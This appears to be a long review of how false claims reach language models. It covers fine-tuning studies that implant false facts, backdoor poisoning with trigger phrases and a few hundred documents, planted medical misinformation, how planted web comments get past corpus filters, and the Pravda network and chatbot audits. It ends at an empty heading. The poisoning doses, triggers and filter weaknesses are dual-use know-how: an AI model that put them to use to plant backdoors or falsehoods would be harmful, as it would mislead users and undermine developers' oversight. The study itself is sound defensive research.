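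The scoring explains only part of the gap. The direct test compares the probabilities of two named capitals, and a model fails it if the false one is even slightly more probable. In the game, the false capital normally has to win at least three of the four questions that separate it from the true one. But even on a single question separating the two, the smallest model gave the answer that fits the false capital on only 42.4 percent of boards, though it always gave the false capital the higher probability when completing a sentence. After truthful training, the figure for a single question was 27 to 29 percent.

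The training text may also help explain the gap between what models answer and what they decide. Tian and Rizoiu used short sentences built from a few templates. These resemble the paraphrases that Slocum and colleagues found worked well for direct questions but poorly for wider use. When Slocum and colleagues trained models on varied documents instead, the training did affect what the models did in practical tasks. The gap can therefore be small, and its size in the capitals game shouldn't be treated as constant.

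A correct answer doesn't guarantee a correct decision either. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those cases included 26 of the 63 boards on which the smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of the 18 on which the next smallest did. In those cases, the false statements had nearly erased the preference for the truth without reversing it, which a test that reports only the preferred answer would not show.

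### The bushfire posts

Tian and Rizoiu also studied a real piece of misinformation. In January 2020, Facebook posts falsely claimed that police in the Australian state of New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during that season's bushfires. Police said 183 people had faced legal action over fires, including cautions, and 24 of them had been charged over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose.

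The researchers trained a small Qwen model on text that included 100 passages from the posts, 1.76 percent of the total. They trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. They repeated each kind of training three times and asked each model for 12 short pieces about the fires, such as summaries and public briefings. Ten of the 12 requests didn't mention arson.

Models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral text and 3 of 36 after corrected posts. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, while others said police had arrested 13 or 133 people. Searching the answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

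To find out which part of the posts led models to repeat the false story, the researchers wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording independently. When the passages mentioned "arrests for arson", models asserted such arrests in 58 percent of answers if the number given was correct (24) and in 67 percent if it was false (183). Models never asserted such arrests when the passages described the charges correctly, whichever number was given. The percentages are rough because there were only 12 answers per condition, but the difference between the two wordings appeared in all three repetitions. Models learned the false story separately from the false number, so correcting the number would not have stopped them from repeating the story.

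With further training, the models gave the false number less often but kept giving figures that were too high. In a separate test, the researchers asked the models how many people police had charged and checked whether each answer exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100, when the true figure exceeds neither. As training continued, answers of exactly 183 fell from 22 to 3 of 48, and 15 of the original 22 changed to 133. Over the same period, failed checks rose from 78 to 86 of 96. But by the end, models trained on neutral text also failed 68 of 96 checks, and those trained on corrected posts failed 48, so the false posts explain only some of these errors.

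### What correction repaired

Leaving the false statements out of later training did not undo their effect. In the capitals study, Tian and Rizoiu gave misled models 2,048 further updates on text that didn't mention the countries concerned. Answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training on true statements about those countries worked much better, at least on direct questions. In one version of the study, the original false statements had replaced the true ones. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4 percent of comparisons. But they picked the right card in the game only 10.8 percent of the time, slightly below the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. Models that got the same correction but had never seen the false statements scored 88.4 percent.

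This doesn't mean that the models had retained the falsehood. They picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. Their replies to the yes-or-no questions had become close to random, and they did badly even when the true and false capitals required the same reply. Correction had restored the fact and removed the error, but the combination of false training and correction had somehow damaged the models' ability to use the fact in another kind of question.

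The damage did not occur in every case. When the original training had added false statements alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, corrected models still scored 82.7 percent in the game, down from 88.8, with no consistent difference from models that had never been misled. In Llama and Gemma models, the same kind of correction also harmed models with no false training, so the harm there can't show a lasting effect of misinformation. The striking result comes from three runs of a small model, but it suggests that developers who correct a falsehood should test the model on tasks that depend on the fact as well as on the fact itself.

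### Implications for the three views

The frequency view fits the evidence well when true and false statements compete directly. The results of Churina and colleagues support it, as do those from Tian and Rizoiu's two smallest models, whose training text kept 465 true statements for each country. With 500 false statements, 52 percent of the statements were false, and the models preferred the false capital in 18 of 33 cases, or 55 percent. With 1,000, the false share was 68 percent and the models always preferred the false capital, as one would expect when a test records only which answer a model prefers and not by how much.

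Training on 40,000 documents for each claim implanted a false golf story about Dustin Johnson firmly but a false law of gravity only weakly, so frequency in the new text can't explain the difference. Plausibility might, but the model had presumably already read far more about gravity than about Johnson, and it may have resisted the false law because it had seen the correct one so often. Separating these explanations would require counting the relevant documents in the original corpus, which Slocum and colleagues did not do.

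Alternatively, the inverse cube law may have failed to stick because it conflicts with so much other knowledge, as the consistency view would predict. That view also fits the finding that documents work better when they agree with one another. Models took up the more plausible claims easily, which resembles Krestnikov's finding that small models had no general preference for truth over a consistent false rule. The clearest test would compare two claims that were equally common in the original corpus but differed in how much other knowledge they contradicted, and none of these experiments did that.

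The evidence counts most against a simple version of the persona view, in which a model accepts or rejects each document according to who wrote it. Changing the names and institutions had almost no effect, and an assistant whose post-training favored a careful speaker still adopted the claims as its own. But the synthetic documents included textbooks and academic papers that all supported the claim, so a model predicting what a careful expert would write would likely give the false answer. The evidence against the persona view would be stronger if a model adopted a claim that appeared only in forum posts and that textbooks in the same corpus denied.

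### From fine-tuning to pretraining

All of the main results above come from further training of finished models, with the claim taking up a far larger share of the data than it would in pretraining. In the experiments of Slocum and colleagues, half of the documents supported one claim. The same 20 million tokens would make up about 0.0003 percent of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, scattered among trillions of other tokens, some of which would contradict the claim. The model would also go through post-training afterwards, whereas a claim implanted in a finished model has the advantage of being among the last things the model learned.

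How often a claim appears probably matters in pretraining too. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared six checkpoints from one pretraining run and found that the more often a fact occurred in the corpus, the more likely the model was to recall it. The relationship appeared early and became stronger with training. The thresholds are much less likely to carry over. These experiments don't show whether 2,000 documents would be enough to implant a claim during pretraining.

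Plausibility should also work differently in pretraining. A finished model has already learned about gravity before it is trained on the false documents, but a model at the start of pretraining has not, so it learns the truth and the falsehood together. Resistance to an implausible claim would have to build up during pretraining, so the claim might stick more easily early than late, unless later text overwrites it.

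The evidence is mixed on whether source credibility affects what a model learns in pretraining. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a stronger effect in larger models and reproduced a weak one in a tiny model trained from scratch. Pretraining also gives a model far more text from which to learn which sources are reliable. But the effect weakened as they increased the batch size, the amount of text used for each update, and pretraining uses very large batches.

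Some of the harm in these studies comes from fine-tuning itself. When Tian and Rizoiu trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on false claims about capitals, its score on a broad knowledge test fell by 4.4 points. Training on true claims lowered the score by only 0.3 points less. Without that comparison, most of the loss would have looked like an effect of misinformation.

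## False claims written to reach language models

Unlike the researchers in the fine-tuning experiments, propagandists do not control a model's training text, but they can publish pages on the open web and hope that developers collect them. Placing text in a corpus to change what a model says or does is called poisoning. The same pages can reach a chatbot's users much sooner through web search. People who warn about "LLM grooming", meaning propaganda aimed at language models, often have both routes in mind, and sceptics doubt that either has much effect. Controlled experiments show that planted text can change a model through training, but nearly all the evidence about real propaganda concerns search.

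### A few hundred documents and a trigger

Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They generally used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens.

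The researchers tried to create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only after a trigger phrase, by adding 100, 250 or 500 training documents in which gibberish followed the phrase. They measured success by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is high for text that is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant that the model's text had clearly degraded. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the 600-million-parameter model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's.

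The number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share in two other tests. In one, a trigger made a Pythia model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned an assistant to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly affected the attack. But further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining would survive realistic post-training.

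These results don't show that 250 web pages can change what a model says about a well-known subject. The trigger presumably never appeared in ordinary text, so gibberish followed it every time in the training data, however much clean text the researchers added. A false claim about a familiar subject has to compete with every page that gives the right answer, so the percentage of false documents probably still matters. If 100,000 documents state a fact correctly and 250 state it wrongly, the false share is about 0.25 percent. A corpus ten times larger would probably contain about ten times as many correct documents, so a propagandist would need ten times as many false ones to keep that share.

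The behavior was also very simple. Producing gibberish after a fixed phrase requires no knowledge, but a model that has taken up a false claim must restate it in new words and apply it to other questions. Slocum and colleagues typically needed thousands of documents to implant a claim, even by fine-tuning.

The finding is more worrying for subjects that hardly anyone has written about. If only ten accurate documents mention a minor official, 250 false ones make up 96 percent of the documents about that official.

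### Medical misinformation

Alber and colleagues (2025) tested a more realistic kind of falsehood, machine-written medical misinformation, in a study in *Nature Medicine*. They planted it in the Pile, a public training corpus that includes papers from the medical database PubMed. According to the technology news site Futurism, which quotes the study, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 percent, with vaccine misinformation. The misinformation filled 2,000 articles and led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content. If that is a relative increase, a model that would have given 100 harmful answers gave about 105.

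The effect is much smaller than the collapse into gibberish, even though Alber and colleagues used eight times as many documents as the 250 that were enough for a backdoor. Much of the difference is probably because the false claims compete with plenty of accurate text about vaccines in the Pile. But the outcomes are not directly comparable, and even a small increase in bad medical advice could harm people if enough of them use the model.

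NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, reports that the most popular open-source medical benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models. This is probably because such benchmarks cover many subjects, so a model that has learned falsehoods about one of them loses few points. A review article, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, concludes that developers should not treat benchmark scores as the main sign of safety and should also test models on deliberate misinformation.

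The researchers propose checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of known relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. In a simulation, this check caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content from poisoned models. That figure is the check's sensitivity and does not measure how often it would also flag good advice. Because the check looks only at the answer, it could catch a falsehood from either training or search. However, it depends on a database of established facts, and no such database exists for breaking news.

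### Whether planted text survives curation

Both teams put their documents directly into the training text, but a propagandist's page first has to get past a crawler and the developer's filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text in public comment sections would get past both. They replaced comments in archived copies of pages, without posting anything on real websites, and ran the copies through the filters used for the Olmo 3 corpus.

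They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. The program that converts web pages to plain text kept 71.9 percent of the inserted comments. Only 5.5 percent of the remaining pages then passed the filters, which remove badly formed pages, pages that aren't in English and pages of low quality. The estimated share of crawled pages that could carry a planted comment into the corpus is therefore

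0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13 percent. Graf and colleagues point out that Wikipedia supplies a smaller share of the documents in that corpus, 0.067 percent. But their estimate assumes that someone manages to comment on every page with a comment section. Many sites may block automated posting in ways that an archived page does not show, and other developers' filters may remove more or less.

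Pages with planted comments passed the filters nearly as often (5.5 percent) as pages with their original comments (7.2 percent). The filters score whole pages, so a short false statement at the bottom of a good article barely changes the score. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In a separate test, rewriting removed the kind of gibberish used for backdoors but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. Curation may therefore stop gibberish backdoors, the attack that worked best in the laboratory, but let ordinary false statements through.

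Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model gave new statements favoring that company a higher probability than the same statements with the names swapped. The table shows results for their smallest and largest models, with the amount of planted text given as a share of all training tokens.

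| Model | No planted text | 0.001% planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters, after pretraining | 55.3% | 58.3% | 64.8% | 73.9% |
| The same model after instruction tuning | 56.5% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, after pretraining | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| The same model after instruction tuning | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.6% | 54.0% |

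At the lowest dose, the larger model was trained on about 520,000 planted tokens, slightly more than the 250 backdoor documents contained. Its preference shifted by 11 points. Ordinary instruction tuning then removed most of the shift, even though the tuning data contained nothing about these companies. Less of the effect remained in the larger models than in the smallest ones. These results are encouraging, but all of these models are tiny by commercial standards, and a mild preference between two companies may fade more easily than a specific false story.

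### The Pravda network

The best-known real campaign is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites run from Moscow. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, reports that it publishes tens of thousands of articles a week. The sites only republish false stories from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and other propaganda outlets, apparently to reach search engines and language models more than human readers. At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, the propagandist John Mark Dougan claimed that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

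Sadeghi is an editor at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites and sells AI developers data on false claims, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The propagandists' claims need similar caution. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets.

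The most direct search for Pravda's articles in training data is *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by DFRLab, the digital forensics lab of the American think tank the Atlantic Council. The lab found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Slocum and colleagues used the same number of documents to implant a single claim, but Pravda's pages cover many different stories. The pages are also a tiny part of Common Crawl, which adds roughly 2 billion pages a month, and developers' filters may remove many of them.

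DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned from these pages. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model without assistant training, but the model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed. The lab tested older propaganda instead. It gave the model the first sentence of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model continued the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The same method recovered nothing from a website belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

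The RT result is good evidence that the article, or copies of it, reached one model's training data. But completing a known text is the weakest level of uptake, so it doesn't show that the model accepts the story. DFRLab has solid evidence that Pravda's pages are in a widely used archive, but none yet that they have changed a model's answers.

DFRLab nevertheless predicts that the pages will almost certainly skew future models, and it cites the finding about 250 documents as if it applied to answers in general. It also argues that a poisoned model can only be fixed by retraining it completely. But Souly and colleagues and Graf and colleagues both found that further training weakened the effects of planted text, so the damage may often be less permanent than DFRLab suggests.

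### Gaps in coverage

Propaganda has its best chance of influencing language models on subjects with few or no reliable pages, which researchers who study search engines call data voids. Journalists had, by contrast, covered the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha extensively, and Sadeghi reports that when NewsGuard asked leading chatbots about it, all but DeepSeek correctly called it a Russian atrocity. DeepSeek repeated the Chinese government's position.

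Chatbots did much worse on the story of Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 instructor whom Russian state media reported killed in an attack in Ukraine in January 2025. Several chatbots repeated the story as fact, although the Danish military said it had no such instructor. Nobody had reason to write that this man did not exist before the story appeared, so a search for his name and the attack would have found mostly false reports.

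A void could cause the same trouble in training. An invented person's name resembles a backdoor trigger, because there is no accurate text about it to offset what the propagandist writes. The result of Souly and colleagues may therefore apply better to stories like this one than to famous facts, though they tested only artificial behaviors. If journalists debunk a story soon after it appears, the void can close before training begins, and the next model may be trained on the correction alongside the falsehood.

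Sadeghi cites tests by the *Times* of London and a Nordic research group in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda in languages such as Gaelic, Finnish and Danish, where fewer reliable pages compete with it. Graf and colleagues also expect planted text to make up a larger share of the training data in such languages.

### Whether the audits show grooming

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33 percent of answers. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions, chose obscure ones designed to evade safeguards, and included in the 33 percent some answers that had identified the claims as disinformation.

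They ran their own audit a month later, putting 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 of these, or 5 percent, supported a false claim. Gemini had the highest rate, at 13.5 percent. Thirty-four answers, or 8 percent, linked to a Pravda site. Four of those used the link to support the false claim. About ten others presented it as one side of "conflicting reports", which could still mislead a reader.

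The links appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda's stories. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced such links across all kinds of questions, and that chatbots cite Pravda when they can find nothing better. But a campaign that deliberately filled data voids would produce the same pattern. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes grooming as an attempt to target these gaps, and Riddle, a publication about Russia, also considers the two sets of findings compatible. The audit is better evidence that most users will rarely see Pravda's claims than that nobody is trying to exploit the gaps.

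The study by Alyukov and colleagues can't show whether the false answers came from training. They explain in the *Additional methodological details* appendix that every chatbot could search the web but didn't have to. A link to Pravda shows that the chatbot retrieved a page, but a false answer without a link could have come from either training or a web search.

### Audits of current news

Later audits have the same problem, though their designs reveal different things. The technology news site The Decoder reported on NewsGuard's audit of August 2025. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR published *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, which gives the results of a test it had run with NewsGuard. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported on its own trial the same month.

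| Audit | Design | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Ten chatbots answer questions about false claims in the news | They repeat the claims in 35 percent of cases |
| NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 | Chatbots, search engines and AI search summaries get 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods | The chatbots debunk the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time |
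| Full Fact, August 2026 | Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT models get questions before and after a fact check appears | Full Fact records 39 major errors in five months |

NewsGuard's figure had been 18 percent a year earlier, according to ITdaily, so the error rate had roughly doubled. But the chatbots had declined to answer 31 percent of the questions in 2024 and none in 2025. Among the questions they did answer, the error rate rose from 26 to 35 percent, a much smaller increase. The share of all questions that they answered without repeating the falsehood also rose, from 51 to 65 percent. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the change to web access and fewer refusals. Since developers made both changes in the same year, the comparison can't separate their effects, and it offers little reason to think that the models learned more falsehoods in training.

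Claude repeated 10 percent of the false claims, while Inflection's chatbot repeated 57 percent. Perplexity, which had debunked every claim in 2024, repeated 47 percent.

The falsehoods in NPR's test first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so many were probably too recent to be in the models' pretraining data. NPR asked, for example, why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot rejected the premise. NPR also counted how often each tool failed to challenge a falsehood at all. A search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google, which makes one of the summaries, objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and that the questions were not typical of what people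 ask.

This test may give some evidence about the effects of training, though not about which falsehoods a model has learned. The AI tools cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as the search engines linked to them. If the chatbots drew on sources of similar quality and still misled users less often, part of their advantage probably came from how training had shaped their use of those sources.

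The result also can't be compared directly with NewsGuard's 35 percent, because the questions and products were different, and an answer can fail to debunk a claim without repeating it.

NPR asked its questions in English, but it cites a recent study in *Nature* in which models described China's government and leaders more favorably when asked in Chinese. The study found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. The researchers think state control of the media influenced the answers. A government that shapes most of the news in a language may affect models' answers without setting up websites aimed at models.

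Full Fact's trial comes closest to an experiment on search. From February 2026, its reporters asked models about a claim just before publishing an article that debunked it, then asked again afterwards. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model first identified a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window as real, but all three later gave the correct answer. In other cases, models cited Full Fact's article in their new answers. A model's weights would hardly have changed between the two questions, so such corrections almost certainly came from retrieval.

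The article did not always help. Two Gemini models still described an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II space mission as genuine, and Grok corrected one error about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly stated that he was not the mayor. Of the 39 errors Full Fact lists, 33 came before publication and six came afterwards. Full Fact does not give the total number of answers, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. Many of the errors concern where a picture or video came from, which a model can get wrong without having learned a false story. Google said that Full Fact had used outdated Gemini models through a developer channel, and OpenAI said that the charity had not tested the ordinary version of ChatGPT.

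To measure how planted pages affect a model through training, an auditor would need to switch search off and compare two similar models, one with training data recent enough to include the pages and one trained without them. None of these audits made that comparison.

### Defences for search and for training

A false story can still reach a chatbot through another site after an operator blocks the original site from search results. The Decoder reports that after Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda directly in March 2025, it began using the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media site. Sadeghi adds that Pravda keeps registering new domains, and that chatbots that no longer cited it repeated some of the same stories from other sources. Blocking sites therefore works best when operators also check the claims themselves.

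Filling the gaps may do more. Alyukov and colleagues recommend supporting journalism and research on neglected subjects, and warning users when a search returns few reliable results. Full Fact's trial suggests that a single good article can sometimes be enough if the search tool finds it and the model uses it.

For training data, Graf and colleagues suggest that developers separate comments from the main text of a page and either remove them or filter them more strictly. Developers could also flag pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare archived copies of a page to see what visitors have added. Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and moderating comments. DFRLab recommends checking public archives for known propaganda before training, especially at smaller companies that rely on those archives and have weaker filters. A blocklist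 of Pravda's domains would miss copies of its stories on other sites, as it does in search.

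## Whether a learner's credulity predicts which ideas spread

Propagandists who write for language models expect a story to spread further once models accept it. Whether they are right depends on how closely spread follows credulity, which is how readily a learner accepts a claim. If the link were close, researchers could use how easily a language model accepts claims to predict which ones would spread among people. The best argument for such a link comes from mathematical models of learners who teach one another, but those models assume that every learner passes on what it has learned, and people often don't.

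### Chains of learners

In iterated learning, each learner learns from what the previous one produced, as in the game of telephone. Griffiths and Kalish (2005), in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, used chains of such learners to study why human languages have so many features in common, but the mathematics applies to any set of competing hypotheses. Each learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any evidence. It then sees some data and uses Bayes' rule to compute the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the data. Finally, it picks a hypothesis and produces data for the next learner.

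Griffiths and Kalish proved that if learners sample, meaning they pick each hypothesis with probability equal to its posterior, a long chain of learners ends up reflecting the prior, regardless of what the first learner heard.

Suppose, for example, that there are two explanations for a factory's closure, theft and debt. Before hearing anything, every learner gives theft a probability of 0.8. Each learner then tells the next one a single sentence, which names the explanation the speaker believes 90 percent of the time and the other one 10 percent of the time. Bayes' rule gives

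P(theft | hears "theft") = (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.973

P(theft | hears "debt") = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.308

If one learner believes theft caused the closure, the next believes debt did with a probability of 0.9 × 0.027 + 0.1 × 0.692, or about 0.094. If one learner believes in debt, the next believes in theft with a probability of 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308, or about 0.374. A switch to theft is therefore about four times as likely as a switch away from it, and the probability that a learner believes in theft settles at 0.374 / (0.374 + 0.094) = 0.8, which is the prior. If the first learner believed in debt, the probability of theft is 0.37 for the second learner, 0.57 for the third and 0.77 for the sixth, whatever the real reason for the closure.

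The general proof is short. If learners already hold hypotheses in proportion to the prior, the data they produce have exactly the frequencies that the next learner expects. Averaging the posterior over those data gives the prior back:

Σ P(h | d) × P(d) = P(h)

Here h is a hypothesis, d is a possible set of data, and the sum runs over every d. Once a chain has reached the prior, it stays there.

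Reaching that point can take a long time. When the data are more informative, each learner more often adopts the previous learner's hypothesis. In a simulation by Griffiths and Kalish in which each learner saw ten examples, some languages dominated for hundreds of generations. An idea that people explain clearly and often could therefore stay common for a long time even if learners are biased against it.

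### When the result fails

The result depends on sampling, but some learners may instead maximise, always picking the hypothesis with the highest posterior. In the factory example, a maximiser adopts whichever explanation it hears, because 0.973 and 0.692 are both above one half. The prior has no effect, and in the long run each explanation is equally common. If the prior for theft were 0.95, a maximiser would choose theft even after hearing "debt", and soon everyone would accept that explanation. Maximising can thus hide a bias completely or greatly exaggerate it. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, show that the outcome for maximisers also depends on how much data passes between learners and how accurate it is.

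The chain can also get stuck if it contains more than one "sink", a hypothesis that no later learner abandons. The sink it ends up in then depends on where it started. The proof also assumes that all learners have the same prior and that each hears from a single predecessor. When learners hear from several people, their biases no longer determine the outcome so directly. If learners can also observe the world, for example by reading the factory's accounts, the facts can affect what they end up believing.

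Even where a bias determines the outcome, testing one learner may not reveal it. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes two experiments in which adults learned a small artificial language from the previous participant's output. The language initially contained unpredictable variation. Each learner had only a weak bias against this, but the variation gradually disappeared as the language passed from learner to learner.

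It is unclear whether language models meet the proof's conditions. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses chains to estimate models' priors, but acknowledges that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) proposes a way to identify whether a model decides randomly or deterministically. Decoding settings may matter too, since greedy decoding makes a model behave more like a maximiser.

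### Cultural attraction

The anthropologist Dan Sperber and others developed cultural attraction theory, which leads to a similar conclusion without assuming that learners use Bayes' rule. It starts from the observation that people usually reconstruct a story rather than copy it exactly. Their reconstructions tend to change in the same directions, converging on forms called attractors.

In the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments, people reproduced stories and images from memory, each working from the previous person's version. According to *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, he reported that people simplified the material, emphasised certain details and made the rest fit what they already knew. The paper also cites later chains in which people learned a mathematical relationship from examples. These chains drifted towards preferred forms,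 such as an upward-sloping straight line, whatever relationship the first person saw.

Kempe and colleagues (2015) had chains of children aged five to eight and chains of adults reproduce random dot patterns from memory. The patterns became simpler faster in the children's chains. This fits a wider human preference for patterns that a short computer program could produce, which *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (Gauvrit, Zenil and Tegnér, 2015) describes in perception and in judgements of randomness.

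The experiment shows that a learner's limits affect what survives, but remembering a simpler pattern isn't credulity. Children's weaker memory could explain the difference without any difference in how readily they believe what they hear. The same caution applies to iterated learning, because the prior covers everything that makes one hypothesis easier to adopt than another.

*The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) contrasts cultural attraction, which emphasizes how people transform ideas, with theories in which people select among ideas, for instance by copying prestigious people or the majority. If those theories are right, an idea's spread may depend more on who already holds it than on how easy it is to believe. Jansson adds that beliefs often come in groups, so a person may adopt one because it goes with others they already hold.

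### Acceptance, passing on and contact

In a chain experiment, every participant must produce something for the next one. Outside the laboratory, an idea also needs people who choose to pass it on and other people who hear it:

new believers per believer = share who pass it on × people each of them reaches × share of those who accept it

Suppose that 40 percent of people who hear a claim accept it, and 5 percent of believers pass it on to 20 people each. Each believer then produces 0.05 × 20 × 0.4 = 0.4 new believers on average. Now suppose that only 10 percent of people who hear a second claim accept it, but 60 percent of believers pass it on, again to 20 people each. Each believer then produces 0.6 × 20 × 0.1 = 1.2 new believers on average.

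If both claims start with 1,000 believers, the first gains 400 more, then 160, then 64, and dies out after convincing about 1,670 people. The second gains 1,200, then 1,440, and keeps growing until it runs out of new people to reach, even though people are four times as likely to accept the first. Even if everyone who heard the first claim believed it, each believer would produce only one new believer, so the number of new believers would not grow from one round to the next.

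Acceptance still matters, because doubling it doubles the result if nothing else changes. But it reliably predicts which of two claims will spread further only if people pass both on equally often and to the same number of others. A claim can even spread without anyone believing it. If 10 percent of the people who hear a joke about a politician send it to 20 others, each sender produces two new senders.

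### Belief and sharing among people

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are less gullible than many commentators suppose. He says they check claims against what they already believe and judge how far to trust the speaker, and that most attempts at mass persuasion fail. If he is right, whether people accept a claim depends heavily on the claim itself and its source, so a general measure of someone's credulity would predict little.

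Sharing is also only weakly related to belief. Pennycook and colleagues (2021) found that a headline's truth strongly affected whether people judged it accurate but had little effect on whether they said they would share it. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, cite Pennycook and Rand's finding that people shared 16 percent of headlines despite judging them inaccurate. People may share a story to amuse friends or show which side they are on.

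Choi and colleagues also analysed three surveys, of 377 to 708 people each, about false claims, such as the claim that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. People who believed the claims more tended to be more willing to share them, though there were many exceptions. The rank correlation was 0.61 for health, 0.42 for climate change and 0.34 for politics. These correlations compare people, so they don't show whether the most believable claims are also the most shared.

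The best-known evidence on actual spread is a study of Twitter by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), which traced about 126,000 chains of retweets of stories that fact-checkers had judged true or false. False stories reached more people than true ones, and spread faster. They were also more novel, which may have made people more eager to share them. But the study counted retweets and did not measure belief, so false stories may have spread further without being easier to believe. Its sample also included only stories that fact-checkers had chosen to check.

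An experiment can change people's beliefs and then test whether their willingness to share also changes. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that argued for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 after arguments for the theory and fell by 12.1 after arguments against it. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant.

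In a later experiment, 1,272 participants also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Each person talked to one of four newer models. Three of the models usually argued as instructed and again changed beliefs substantially in both directions. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theory even when told to support it.

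Arguments against the theory changed what participants were willing to post much more than arguments for it did. After arguments against it, the share willing to publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to publish one opposing it rose by 22.2. After arguments for it, the share willing to publish a supporting post rose by no more than 8.8 points with any model, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Arguments against the theory also had the larger effect on sharing among people whose beliefs had not moved towards the chatbot's position.

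Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious when they might spread something false, because this could damage their reputations. If so, an argument could make a theory more widely believed without making it spread much faster. For ethical reasons, however, participants published nothing, and people may behave differently when a post is real.

This does not necessarily conflict with the Twitter study. Costello and colleagues measured the average willingness of people who were unsure about a theory, whereas a small group of enthusiastic users is enough to spread a false story on Twitter. Retweeting a surprising story also takes less effort and personal commitment than writing a post.

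In the experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, whichever side the chatbot took. Such people are easier to mislead but also easier to correct, so their credulity could help corrections spread as well as falsehoods. This is another reason not to treat credulity as simply a weakness. Age and political affiliation were not reliably related to how much people changed their minds.

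### Transmission chains with language models

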